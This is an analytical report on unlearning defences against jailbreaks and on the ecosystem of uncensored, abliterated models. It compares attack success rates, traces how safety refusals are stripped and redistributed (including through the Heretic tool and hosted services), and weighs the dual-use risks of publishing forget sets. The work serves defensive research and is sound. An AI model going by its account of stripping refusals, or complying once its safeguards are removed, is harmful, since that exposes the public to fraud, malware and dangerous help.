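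### What high perplexity measures

Attack success depends on which attacks researchers try, so Zhang and colleagues also measured the perplexity of harmful answers, which requires no attack. If the target model assigns such answers an extremely low probability, it is unlikely to write them whatever the prompt. The table compares the two measures for Llama 3.1 on unseen questions. DPO appears twice because its effect depended heavily on a setting that determines how far it drives refusals and harmful answers apart.

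| Method | Perplexity of harmful answers | Hand-written jailbreaks | Prompts refined by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.71 | 67.8% | 80.0% |
| Refusals only | 1.74 | 54.3% | 69.0% |
| DPO, mild setting | 2.2 | 24.1% | 48.0% |
| RMU | 33,700 | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| Safe Unlearning | 589,000 | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| DPO, strong setting | 855,000 | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1,760,000 | 3.9% | 7.0% |

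The researchers concluded that a good defence requires sufficient unlearning, as shown by high perplexity. Comparing the upper and lower halves of the table supports this, but the relation disappears within the lower half. Safe Unlearning raised perplexity to about 17 times the level RMU did, yet prompts refined by another model succeeded against it more often. By contrast, Mild DPO cut the success of hand-written jailbreaks by almost two thirds while barely changing perplexity. Perplexity can show whether a model has unlearned harmful answers, but a model with a perplexity of a million is no safer than one with a perplexity of 30,000.

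Higher perplexity may not show that a model has forgotten harmful content. The uncensored model Lexi wrote both the training answers and the answers used to measure forgetting, so a target model could raise its perplexity just by learning to avoid Lexi's style.

The size of the numbers suggests that something of this kind did happen. A perplexity of 589,000 means that the typical token had a probability below two in a million. But most words in a harmful answer are ordinary, and a model would still give them a high probability even if it had lost the harmful knowledge. If only one token in five carried that knowledge and the rest stayed likely, each token carrying it would need a probability of around 10^−29 to produce that average. The lowest probability that Zhang and colleagues print for a single token is around 10^−11. Unless a few extreme answers dominate the figure, the target must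 have come to give low probability to these texts as a whole, including their common words.

Rejecting the whole text may be an adequate defence. The jailbreak tests, in which the target writes its own answers, also show that the protection isn't limited to Lexi's style. Neither measure can settle whether the target has lost the knowledge, since a model may retain knowledge that it refuses to write out or assigns a low probability.

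### Whose answers to use

Each of the three studies used only one generator, so none can show directly whether another would have worked better. Zhang and colleagues provide the closest evidence, because they tried the same approach on five target models from three families. If it mattered a great deal how closely the generator and target were related, unlearning should have worked noticeably better on Llama 3.1, which is closely related to their generator, Lexi, than on the other targets.

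After Safe Unlearning, two of the attacks had similar success rates across all five models. Optimised strings succeeded on 4% of unseen questions for Llama 3.1, 5% for Mistral, and between 1% and 5% for the three Qwen2.5 models, while prefilled openings never succeeded. With 100 questions, differences of a few percentage points may be chance. The only larger difference was for prompts refined by another model, which succeeded on 15% of questions for Llama 3.1 and 26% for Mistral, but these two models differ in many ways besides their relation to Lexi.

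Two of the Qwen2.5 models are also larger than Lexi, which has eight billion weights. Lexi's responses were apparently enough to stop a model four times its size from complying with harmful requests. This test can't show whether the larger model still has specialised knowledge that Lexi lacked, because most of HarmBench's standard requests don't require it.

Orgad and colleagues used each target model's own jailbroken answers. This suits a study of how a particular model works, because the answers are sure to reflect what that model can write. But they removed weights instead of training the model to unlearn the answers, so their results don't show how much better a target's own answers would be for unlearning than another model's.

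Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared a model's own answers with another model's in a different kind of training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, they taught models to respond to a prompt containing a misleading addition as they would respond without the addition. They generated the desired responses with the current model or took them from an older one, and called the older model's responses "stale".

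For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, stale responses from GPT-3.5 gave worse results in almost every comparison. Results for jailbreaks were mixed. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more harmless requests after training on the previous version's refusals than after training on its own. Irpan and colleagues suggested that the previous version may not have been outdated enough to do harm. They left open whether the important difference between two models is ability, style or something else.

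Consistency training is only an analogy for unlearning, because it trains a model to imitate the borrowed text, whereas unlearning trains the model away from it. Imitating a weaker model can lower a model's standards. Unlearning can use a weaker model's harmful answers without that risk, though it may not remove knowledge that only the target model has. A generator that works well enough for consistency training may therefore not suit unlearning, and vice versa.

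One experiment could address both the choice of generator and the problem with perplexity. Researchers would collect answers to the same harmful questions from a related uncensored model, an unrelated one and the jailbroken target. They would train a separate copy of the target on each set, then measure every copy's perplexity on all three models' answers to new questions. If each copy had high perplexity mainly on answers from the model that supplied its training set, it would have learned that model's style. If all three copies had similarly high perplexity on all the answers, researchers could use the cheapest generator.

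## How uncensored models are distributed

Researchers usually get uncensored models from the same public sites as everyone else. 10a Labs traced how such models reach those sites and where they go next, using material published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Producers remove the refusals from an open-weight model and publish the result on Hugging Face. Repackagers then compress or convert it to run on a home computer. Registries, catalogues that other software can download models from, offer the copies to users, and programmers build applications with the models.

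To measure this chain, 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms associated with uncensored models and collected everything 15 prolific producers had published. It used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 repositories (the site's folders for models and datasets) and discard about 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies. 10a Labs did not compare GPT-5's decisions with human ones, so the totals are estimates.

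### Many producers, few repackagers

At least 1,055 accounts produced original uncensored models, and 61% of them published only one. At least 1,011 accounts repackaged models, but three of these made 52% of the copies. Repackaging is routine work that a program can do for almost any model. Only 24% of the accounts that produced originals also did any repackaging.

The largest repackager, mradermacher, made 2,905 copies and takes requests from the public. The owner of the third-largest account claims to belong to the same team, so even fewer people may be making the copies than the figures suggest. That account has converted more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary, so some distributors of uncensored models evidently have no special interest in them.

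Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but those from popular producers have far more. For example, huihui-ai published 192 originals, and other accounts made about 1,800 copies of them, or more than nine per original. Without huihui-ai, the average falls to about 1.9.

Producers mostly modify small models from well-known families. About 41% of the models have between three and eight billion weights, a size that home computers can handle. Versions of Chinese models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen, rose from 1% of new repositories in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and have stayed near half since. 10a Labs attributes the growth to Qwen's wide availability, since several leading producers still work mainly on Western models. Unlearning researchers have mostly used target models of similar sizes from the same families, so they can often find a generator related to their target.

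### Why copies outlast the original

When an original uncensored model disappears from Hugging Face, copies in other people's accounts stay online. A repackaged copy contains the whole modified model, so it works without the original. Some copies are also on sites that Hugging Face does not control, such as the registry for Ollama, a program for running models at home. Anyone who has saved a model can also upload it again.

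10a Labs concludes that removing originals does little to reduce supply. This is plausible, but the study did not check what remained after any model was deleted. It could have done so with the second-largest repackager, which disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies after the data collection. 10a Labs writes that these copies survive elsewhere but does not say how many.

Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to other large hosting platforms. The rest may still have had copies in other Hugging Face accounts. A popular model will therefore almost certainly remain available if the original is removed, but an obscure one with no copies may not. Since a few accounts do most of the repackaging, removing them would affect supply more than removing the same number of producers.

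### What Heretic changed

Abliterating a model required some knowledge of its internal workings until late 2025, when Weidmann's program Heretic automated the process. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this had been a job for a senior data scientist, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could now do it.

In the 22 months before Heretic's release, producers published an average of about 89 new originals a month. In the four and a half months after it, they published about 338 a month. Heretic accounted for more than half of the new originals in its first month and again in early 2026. The number of producers grew from about 640 to more than 1,055. Heretic's users were more likely than other producers to publish a second model.

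These figures probably overstate Heretic's effect. If it produced 54% of the 338 models, other methods produced about 155 a month, well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those 155 may be unlabelled Heretic models, because a fifth of all originals carry no information about how their makers modified them. But output was also growing before Heretic. Lin and colleagues, whose counts include repackaged copies, found that the number of new uncensored models per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Because the earlier average covers 22 months of growth, it is probably lower than the rate just before Heretic appeared.

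Programmers published about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth accelerated in mid-2025, several months before Heretic, so the larger supply doesn't explain it either. 10a Labs links the acceleration to improvements in Ollama, which 43% of the applications mention in their documentation, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. The timing alone doesn't prove the link, but the Dolphin family powers 30% of all the applications, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to its presence in Ollama's registry. Programmers seem to choose models that are easy to install, and a few of those meet much of the demand.

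### Why the counts differ

Published totals for uncensored models differ mainly because researchers define the term differently and either include or exclude copies.

| Source | Total | Date | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 models | July 2025 | Models without proper safeguards, including base models that never had any; 8,647 are compressed copies |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 8,608 repositories | September 2025 | Text-generating models found through terms such as "uncensored" and "roleplay", including copies |
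| 10a Labs | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Models whose safeguards someone deliberately removed |
| NPR | More than 6,000 models | May 2026 | Models that Hugging Face lists as abliterated |

Lin and colleagues used a broader definition and a different way of finding models, so the difference of about 3,000 between the first two rows, dated two months apart, isn't evidence of a decline. They started with models and datasets of known status, then had a program infer the status of others from how they were related. For example, a model fine-tuned from an uncensored one on harmful data is probably uncensored too, even if its description doesn't say so. Sokhansanj's search in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* would miss such a model, but could include a role-play model that still refuses harmful requests.

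Without the compressed copies, Lin and colleagues' total falls to 2,951, which is closer to 10a Labs' 3,471 originals. 10a Labs' originals and copies add up to 11,635, almost exactly Lin and colleagues' full total, but this is a coincidence because 10a Labs used a narrower definition and included eight more months of publications.

NPR took its figure from Hugging Face's listing. The figure almost certainly includes repackaged copies, because it covers only one method of removing refusals yet is much higher than 10a Labs' count, two months earlier, of original models made by all methods. NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that abliterated models now outnumber other uncensored ones.

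Together, the studies suggest that there were a few thousand distinct uncensored models by early 2026, and at least twice as many copies. The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's study made up less than half a percent of the more than two million models on Hugging Face at the time.

### What download figures show

The repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million recorded downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million of a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. About a tenth of the repositories had no download figures. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a total of about 179 million.

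Much of the difference comes from models that nobody had uncensored. The ten most downloaded models on Lin and colleagues' list of uncensored models account for nearly half of the list's total downloads. They include the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an ordinary chat model with 10.5 million downloads that Zhang and colleagues tried to make safer through unlearning. The large total mostly reflects demand for open models in general.

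Even an accurate download total would not measure the number of users. Hugging Face counts downloads per repository, and someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again for each new machine. A company can also download a model once and serve thousands of customers. Hugging Face's figures don't include downloads from Ollama's registry.

Five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads Sokhansanj tracked, and twenty accounts received 85.8%. Most of the other 1,283 accounts therefore reached few people, however many models they published.

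### What people build with them

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. About 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and another 16% processed documents. 10a Labs classed 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious because their makers had designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

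The sorting had no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarises documents would have to count as ambiguous. A language model also did the sorting, again without a human check. The 75% figure is therefore weak evidence of what these applications are for.

Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 1,045 GitHub repositories by hand. They found 229 applications that used uncensored models, considered most benign, and classed 14 (6%) as malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or stories. 10a Labs also counted hacking tools, which helps explain its higher share. Such a tool may belong to a criminal or to someone a company pays to find weaknesses in its systems, and the code alone often doesn't show which.

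Neither study shows how many people use the applications. GitHub users can star projects they like or want to follow, and the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found had about 11,600 stars in total, or an average of seven each. This suggests that most are small personal projects.

Developers can build a harmful application on an uncensored model without changing the model further. In one of 10a Labs' cases, a GitHub user built both a hacking assistant and a malware generator on the same Dolphin model. The malicious parts were the instructions given to the model and the software around it.

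### Evidence of criminal use

Lin and colleagues also looked for commercial services and found 52 websites that ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and some offered several services. They count all sexual role-play as cybercrime, although it is legal in many countries when it involves only adults. However, one site, Muah.AI, which had more than 14,000 active users, reportedly hosted role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse, which it had begun to remove.

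Muah.AI had also renamed the two Dolphin models it used, and Lin and colleagues believe it did so to hide the models' origin. Almost half of the 52 sites used models whose licences forbid commercial use. Licence terms evidently don't stop people from selling access to open-weight models.

Lin and colleagues found 32 listings mentioning uncensored models on three underground forums. Twenty advertised applications. In the other 12, experienced users shared advice on building cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. Some sellers claimed to use GPT-J-6B, which has been on Hugging Face since March 2022. They would not have needed anyone to remove refusals from it, because it is a base model.

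The search found only 32 listings, but it relied on the names of known models and would have missed sellers who concealed those names. NPR also reports a few individual cases, including a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack on a building. These listings and reports show that criminals and extremists are interested in the models, but not how often the models helped anyone commit a crime they couldn't have committed otherwise.

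### Hosted services

Users can also access an uncensored model through a company that runs it for them, so they don't need a powerful computer. This matters most for models too large to run at home. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for access to AI models. Other companies have since advertised that they offer such models.

Venice.ai offers 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as uncensored ones. By the company's own figures, the Dolphin model it commissioned from Hartford refuses only 2.2% of requests. According to 10a Labs, community repackagers made and redistributed 73 copies of that model. Venice also sells access to a model that someone modified with Heretic, a hobbyist's tool.

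Abliteration.ai, founded in Palo Alto in 2025, specialises in models without the usual refusals. Gizmodo reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that the company released a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in August 2026. On 23 October, it released a cheaper model, which it described as a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for "product owners and defenders" (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’ at the Worst Possible Time*).

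The company makes two main arguments. Its creator complained on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, that refusals are unpredictable and that a small change in wording can change the result. A co-founder argued that people who defend computer systems need to imitate attackers, and that refusals slow them down. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of TechCrunch reporting, notes that some security firms find such models useful for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models.

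The second argument is strong for security professionals, but the company had not introduced robust identity checks, so attackers could use the same service. The argument also doesn't justify removing refusals on unrelated subjects. According to Wright, TechCrunch found that the service complied with requests for code to steal saved passwords and for help growing a dangerous pathogen. A security tester might need the code, but growing a pathogen has nothing to do with defending computers.

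Several critics object to the whole business. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen predicted a grey market in modified versions of leading models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that legal obligations should extend to companies that run models for others.

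To test the risk, Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's safeguards itself, partly through abliteration. Wright reports that the modified model failed every test of its willingness to refuse questionable requests. Anthropic concluded that state and non-state actors would probably use models like this one to cause harm. That conclusion is a forecast, and Anthropic competes with the makers of open models, but the test confirms that GLM-5.3's refusals can be removed.

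A hosted service is easier to control than a download, because the company can block customers, withdraw models and set limits. Abliteration.ai told Gizmodo that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, and it lets customers add other restrictions. The company has therefore chosen not to build in other limits. It also promises not to keep prompts or answers, which protects customers' privacy but makes misuse much harder to investigate.

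### Where research enters the chain

Lu and colleagues' footnote for the model that generated Eraser's harmful reference responses links to a repackager's account rather than Hartford's, perhaps because a compressed copy of such a large model is much easier to run. These responses therefore depended on the work of the model's original developers, Hartford, who uncensored it, and whoever compressed it.

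Compression probably had little effect on how readily the generator answered. In Lin and colleagues' tests, compressed models responded to 68.1% of harmful prompts without refusing, compared with 71.9% for the models before compression, and the answers were about equally harmful. The tests did not measure accuracy, so the compressed models may still have made more factual mistakes.

Relying on a repackager also makes an experiment harder to repeat. If the repackager's account disappears, other researchers may find another copy of the same original, but a copy compressed differently can give different answers. A hosted service would be even less reliable, since the company can change or withdraw the model and the researchers have no files to keep. The safest course is to save the exact files used to generate the forget set.

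Harmful answers from uncensored models can also become training data for other uncensored models. Lin and colleagues identified 398 datasets with harmful content and 454 uncensored models trained on such data. Language models wrote at least 55 of the datasets, and 11 had descriptions that explicitly named uncensored models as the source. A forget set contains the same kind of material, so anyone who obtains one can produce another uncensored model by ordinary fine-tuning on it.

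## The dual-use problem and how researchers handle it

Research is dual-use when people can apply it to cause harm as well as to prevent it. A forget set made with an uncensored model is a clear case, because the answers that researchers use to teach a model what to avoid can also be used to train a model to comply with harmful requests. Critics can object that this research makes uncensored models look respectable, creates new collections of harmful answers, publishes some of them and supplies data for removing safeguards. How serious these objections are depends mostly on what the answers contain and who can get them.

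### Whether research makes uncensored models respectable

Makers of uncensored models usually defend them on grounds of ownership, curiosity or free access to information. Safety research gives them another argument, and a hosting site might hesitate to remove a model that scientists use. Readers can also find these models through papers. Lu and colleagues, for example, link to the model they used as a generator.

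The researchers can argue that the models were already public and popular, so a few citations are unlikely to have increased demand much. Comparing a model's downloads before and after a paper cited it would test this.

Research is a weak reason for a hosting site to keep uncensored models freely available. A team needs only one copy of the model that generates its harmful responses, which it can store on its own machine and share with anyone who wants to repeat the experiment. Laboratories could also let outside researchers use helpful-only models under supervision. A reasonable compromise is for papers to identify the exact model without linking to it.

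### What a collection of harmful answers adds

The usual defence of a forget set is that its answers add little to what a search engine would find, which is probably true of much of the material in these studies. One of Zhang and colleagues' training questions, for example, was about spreading disease through a city's water supply, but the excerpt they print from the answer contains no biology.

Researchers who defend a forget set as too vague to be dangerous can't also claim that unlearning it removes dangerous knowledge. If the answers contain nothing that a search wouldn't find, an attacker can easily replace whatever the target model forgets. Unlearning them may still be worthwhile, since the ripple effect suggests that forgetting even vague answers can make a model less able to produce harmful ones in general.

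Checking the answers for accuracy would make unlearning more reliable, but it also makes the dual-use problem worse. An uncensored model's wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones, so the model is less help to an attacker who can't tell them apart. With a set that experts have corrected, he wouldn't need to.

The comparison with a search engine also weakens as open models improve, because a capable model's answers may be much more useful than any single page. A search returns scattered documents, whereas the model can combine their information, adapt it to what the user has available and suggest what to do when a step fails.

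The argument that the models are already public is somewhat stronger, because anyone could ask the same model the same questions. It fails if the researchers have improved the answers, or if the answers came from a laboratory's internal helpful-only model, which outsiders can't query.

### Why biology and cybersecurity are different

A generic benchmark includes many requests that an ordinary adult could fulfil without help, such as writing an insulting message. A model's answer may save time, but it seldom determines whether the harm happens. In biology, a lack of expertise can stop someone from causing harm, so one accurate answer to a difficult practical question could matter more than hundreds of answers about petty fraud. The possible damage is also far greater, and nobody can withdraw the answer once it has spread.

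In cybersecurity, a model's harmful answer may be a working program that a user can run without understanding it and aim at many computers at once. The program can lose its value when the software's maker fixes the flaw it exploits, so researchers can sometimes wait for the fix before publishing. Waiting helps much less in biology, where there may be no equivalent fix.

The subject of a question is therefore only a rough guide to how dangerous the answer is. The water-supply answer contained little information despite its alarming subject, and a dry technical answer could be far more useful to an attacker. Reviewing a generator well means checking what information it can supply, which is hard without specialists.

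### Harmful examples in print

Readers need some examples to judge what a method removes. For instance, they can tell how generic some of the forget set is only because Zhang and colleagues' paper prints the answers. Printing examples in full is harder to justify, since a short excerpt or description often shows the same thing.

Zhang and colleagues shorten two sets of instructions for building a weapon, but print much more of two articles that deny the scale of the Armenian genocide. A list of the arguments would have shown how the articles differ without reproducing propaganda, which can do harm just by being read. Their appendix also contains a complete harmful answer about insider trading, as part of a prompt they gave to GPT-4o. They had a better reason to print this answer in full, because other researchers need the exact prompt to repeat the step.

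Lu and colleagues put a content warning below their abstract. They also shorten their harmful examples, which they say was to save space. In their ethics statement, they say that the harmful text doesn't represent their views and that they include it only to test the method. They don't discuss whether someone could misuse the forget set. The July 2024 version of Zou and colleagues' paper has neither a warning nor an ethics statement, though its examples of harmful answers show little more than the opening words.

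A warning protects readers who would rather not see such material, but it does nothing to stop someone who is looking for it.

### What the researchers released

All three groups published code. Zhang and colleagues released more of their data than the others, at least for Safe Unlearning, the earlier version of their study. Its public repository includes the full training set, with 100 harmful questions from AdvBench and five answers to each from an uncensored model. They also released two trained models, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

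| | Lu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content warning | Below the abstract | None at the start of the paper | None |
| Generator | Named, with a link | Named | Not named |
| Harmful answers in the paper | Shortened | Several, some at length | Mostly opening words |
| Code | Public | Public for the earlier version | Public |
| Harmful training answers | Paper announces no release | 500 public for the earlier version | Paper announces no release |

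Kale and Harris took a more cautious approach with ConceptGuard. They released their harmful answers with a notice in which they limited them to research and asked for responsible use, but the notice can't enforce this. The answers came from a dataset that was already public, so restricting the new copy would have achieved little. Their main addition to the harmful half was to sort it by concept, which makes it easier for researchers, and anyone else, to choose a subject.

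### Training in the opposite direction

Kale and Harris warn that someone could use their data to make a model less safe. Their experiment confirms that models become much more likely to give harmful answers after being trained to imitate a published set of them. The makers of the original dataset had labelled these answers "rejected", as examples of what a model should avoid. Before unlearning, Kale and Harris fine-tuned four models on the answers and had a language model score their responses to related harmful questions. The average harm score rose from 0.06–0.11 in the original models to 0.54–0.65 after fine-tuning.

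The questions closely followed the training answers, so part of the increase may reflect memorisation. The result also doesn't show that the models would comply with every kind of harmful request. Kale and Harris tried four unlearning methods on each of the four models, but in 14 of the 16 cases the final harm score was still higher than the original model's. A study like this therefore produces unsafe intermediate models, and its finished models may be less safe than the ones it started with.

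Outside the laboratory, Lin and colleagues found hundreds of uncensored models whose makers had trained them on harmful data. The count doesn't show whether any of that data came from unlearning research. Kale and Harris mention this risk but don't cite a case of it.

A person who wants a model without refusals also has easier options. They can download one, or abliterate an existing model without collecting any harmful answers. So for the small models in these studies, publishing a forget set probably makes little difference.

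The reply is weaker if unlearning works. Suppose a developer removes dangerous knowledge from a capable open-weight model so thoroughly that abliteration no longer brings it back. An attacker would then need another source of that knowledge, and the forget set would be an obvious one. Publishing the model and the forget set together, as the Safe Unlearning project did, would partly defeat the purpose of unlearning. The consequences are small when the answers are generic and the models have seven billion parameters, but the same practice would be dangerous with expert knowledge.

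Kale and Harris point out that someone could also use unlearning methods to suppress true or useful information. A government could, for example, remove an inconvenient part of history from a model before distributing it. Doing this requires no harmful answers, so restricting forget sets wouldn't prevent it. Testing what a model has lost, as well as what it still produces, would make such changes easier to detect.

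### How much harmful data the research needs

Testing a defence requires harmful questions, but most tests don't require a prepared collection of answers, because the target model generates them. Researchers often argue that they can't test a defence without harmful data, but this is usually true only of the questions. The tests themselves produce harmful text, so a team that avoids uncensored models will still have to manage dangerous output.

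For training, however, the need for harmful answers is open to dispute. Kale and Harris trained two models on harmless answers and brief refusals of all the harmful questions, with no harmful answers, and the models' harm scores were 0.08 and 0.05. Three of the four unlearning methods left the same two models with scores between 0.19 and 0.27. The fourth, gradient ascent, gave scores about as low as refusal training did but made the models much less helpful.

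The comparison is biased towards refusals, since the unlearned models had first learned the harmful answers and the others never had. Kale and Harris also didn't use jailbreaks, and they caution that a model that learns to refuse hasn't necessarily lost any knowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak tests, 100 refusals gave far less protection than 100 harmful answers. Harmful answers therefore seem worth using when the aim is to withstand jailbreaks, but a team that only wants a model to refuse plain requests could do without them.

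Openness also has a practical benefit, because other groups can find mistakes only if they can repeat the work. But they may not need the original answers to do so. Zhang and colleagues ran Circuit Breakers and RMU on their own forget set to see how the methods performed on different data. An exact replication does need the original answers, but researchers can share them with the few groups that attempt one.

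### Precautions and their costs

The most effective precaution is to leave out the most dangerous subjects. Kale and Harris excluded concepts they considered inherently malicious, such as explicit bioterrorism, and kept those with both harmful and harmless uses. They acknowledge that their benchmark therefore covers moderate harms such as fraud and disinformation but no catastrophic ones. Because of the ripple effect, training on milder subjects may also protect against worse ones, but this is least certain for expert knowledge, which these studies hardly tested.

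Researchers can withhold the harmful responses and publish everything others need to generate a similar set. Other groups then have to do that work themselves, which takes time and may give different results. Researchers can also share the responses through gated access, which requires applicants to identify themselves and explain their purpose. Someone has to review the applications, possibly for years, and people who don't belong to a university or company may find it hard to qualify. There is also a risk that a careless recipient makes the whole set public.

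Machines with no internet connection reduce the risk of leaks and theft, and they are affordable because models of this size need little computing power. The main drawback is losing access to commercial models. Lu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to process their harmful answers, and Zhang and colleagues gave theirs to GPT-4o, so both sent harmful text to an outside company. A team working offline would have to use an open-weight model as the judge instead, and even the best one in Sokhansanj's comparison made more mistakes than GPT-5.

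Deleting the harmful answers after training removes the risk of a later leak, but it also prevents researchers from checking a surprising result. A sensible compromise is to store the answers securely for a fixed period, long enough for other groups to respond to the paper, and then delete them. The team should also delete any intermediate model trained on harmful answers. Deletion does little once the material is online, because other people may have copied it.

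People who check harmful answers need protection as well. In ConceptGuard, two graduate students each reviewed about 1,000 harmful questions and answers to decide whether the underlying concepts also had legitimate uses. Kale and Harris mention in their ethics section that the students were volunteers but don't describe any support for them. Zou and colleagues labelled by hand about 800 responses from an image-and-text model, covering 133 harmful prompts under six conditions. Reasonable protections include pay, short sessions, a choice of subjects and the right to stop without giving a reason, though these make checking slower and more expensive. An automatic filter can reduce the amount people have to read, but somebody still has to check the filter.

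An ethics committee can review a research plan before any harmful text is generated, when the plan is easiest to change. But university committees mainly protect people who take part in research, and may conclude that machine-written text is not their responsibility. They may also have no member who can judge a technical answer. Adding an outside specialist would help but cause some delay.

Researchers submitting to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, must state in a checklist whether their paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. NeurIPS suggests usage rules, access restrictions and safety filters, and acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult to provide. Researchers may answer "no" if they give a reason. They have to consider the issue to complete the checklist, but usually only after they have generated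 the data. They also judge for themselves whether their data is high-risk. The examples NeurIPS gives are pretrained language models, image generators and datasets collected from the internet, so researchers who create a forget set could easily decide that the question doesn't apply to them.

### An invented review

A hypothetical university group wants a chat model to unlearn the secrets of stage magic. In this example, exposing a trick stands for doing real harm. The group plans to have an uncensored model answer 1,000 questions, 900 about tricks that library books already explain and 100 about illusions that working magicians still keep secret. Two students will read every answer, and the group will publish the answers with the trained model.

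The reviewers first ask about the 100 secret illusions. The generator's answers will be useless for training if they are wrong, and the forget set will expose the secrets if they are right. The group offers to have a magician mark the correct answers, but a reviewer points out that this would produce a verified list of secrets. They agree to leave these questions out of the training. Afterwards, the magician will ask the trained model 20 of them, record only whether it reveals the method, and delete the responses. This makes the test less precise, since 20 questions are too few to detect a small improvement.

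The reviewers then consider the students who will read the answers. Reading 900 answers at two minutes each would take 30 hours, so a program will remove obvious refusals and the students will read a random sample of 200, in paid sessions of no more than an hour. Some bad answers will stay in the forget set, but the sample will provide a rough estimate of how many.

The group disagrees about what to publish. One reviewer sees no point in withholding explanations that anyone can find in a library. Another replies that 900 explanations in a uniform format could train a model to expose tricks, even if each is harmless alone. The group decides to publish its code, questions and trained model, but to share the answers only with researchers who want to repeat the training. The first reviewer still considers this restriction excessive.

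Finally, the reviewers require the group to submit the plan again if it switches to a more capable generator. They approved the 900 questions because the current one can provide little information beyond what is in the library books.

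## Which rules apply to uncensored models

No general law in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States forbids removing a model's refusals or publishing the result. Uncensored models are instead subject to the policies of the sites that host them, the licences of the models they derive from, and laws on particular kinds of harmful material and conduct. Some of these rules apply to the model itself, and others to its output or how people use it.

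### Hugging Face's policy

Hugging Face can remove models from its site and suspend the accounts that published them. Its current policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded no change up to October 2026 on its page *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The policy bans all sexual material involving minors and anything that breaks the law. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* also quotes a ban on content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. A clause in ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content* lets Hugging Face moderate other content at its discretion.

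The company can therefore remove uncensored models, but it is less clear that all of them break its rules. Lin and colleagues treat uploading one as a violation. The ban on generating malicious code would support that view if it covered every model able to write such code, but then it would also cover ordinary models that program well. If the ban covers only models intended to write malicious code, most uncensored chat models comply with it.

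In practice, Hugging Face seems to follow the narrower reading. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the company removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. More than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" were on the site in July 2026, and many were still there in November. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* mentions the removal of a modified GLM-5.3 for violating the content policy, which may be the same case.

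One Hugging Face clause comes closer to a rule about refusals. Before uploading a model, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The clause's title refers to Australian users, probably because since December 2024 Australia's online safety standards have covered sites that distribute AI models. Someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals and adds no other safeguard would struggle to show they had minimised this risk. Strict enforcement could require makers of uncensored models to restore refusals, but only on these two subjects.

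### How Hugging Face enforces it

Hugging Face relies mainly on its users to find violations. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, someone who reports a repository chooses a reason, such as an ethical or legal problem, and the report then opens a public discussion. This lets the model's maker reply and other users judge the complaint, but it also warns anyone who wants to save a copy before the model disappears. People can still download a flagged model. Of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified, 16.52% carried a flag and about 9,700 did not.

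Hugging Face acts faster against malware. In 2026, a repository that imitated an OpenAI release delivered a program for stealing passwords and other data. It topped the site's trending list within 18 hours and showed about 244,000 downloads, many of them probably faked, before Hugging Face disabled it (The Hacker News, *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face*, 2026). Investigators found six more repositories with a similar program. One of them posed as an uncensored model, so a researcher looking for a model to generate harmful responses could have downloaded it.

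Malware is easier to detect than missing refusals because it is in the files. According to the Australian regulator's guide to the site, eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face*, a security firm scans models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading. Such a scan can't show whether a model refuses harmful requests, so someone has to test that by running the model and sending it such requests.

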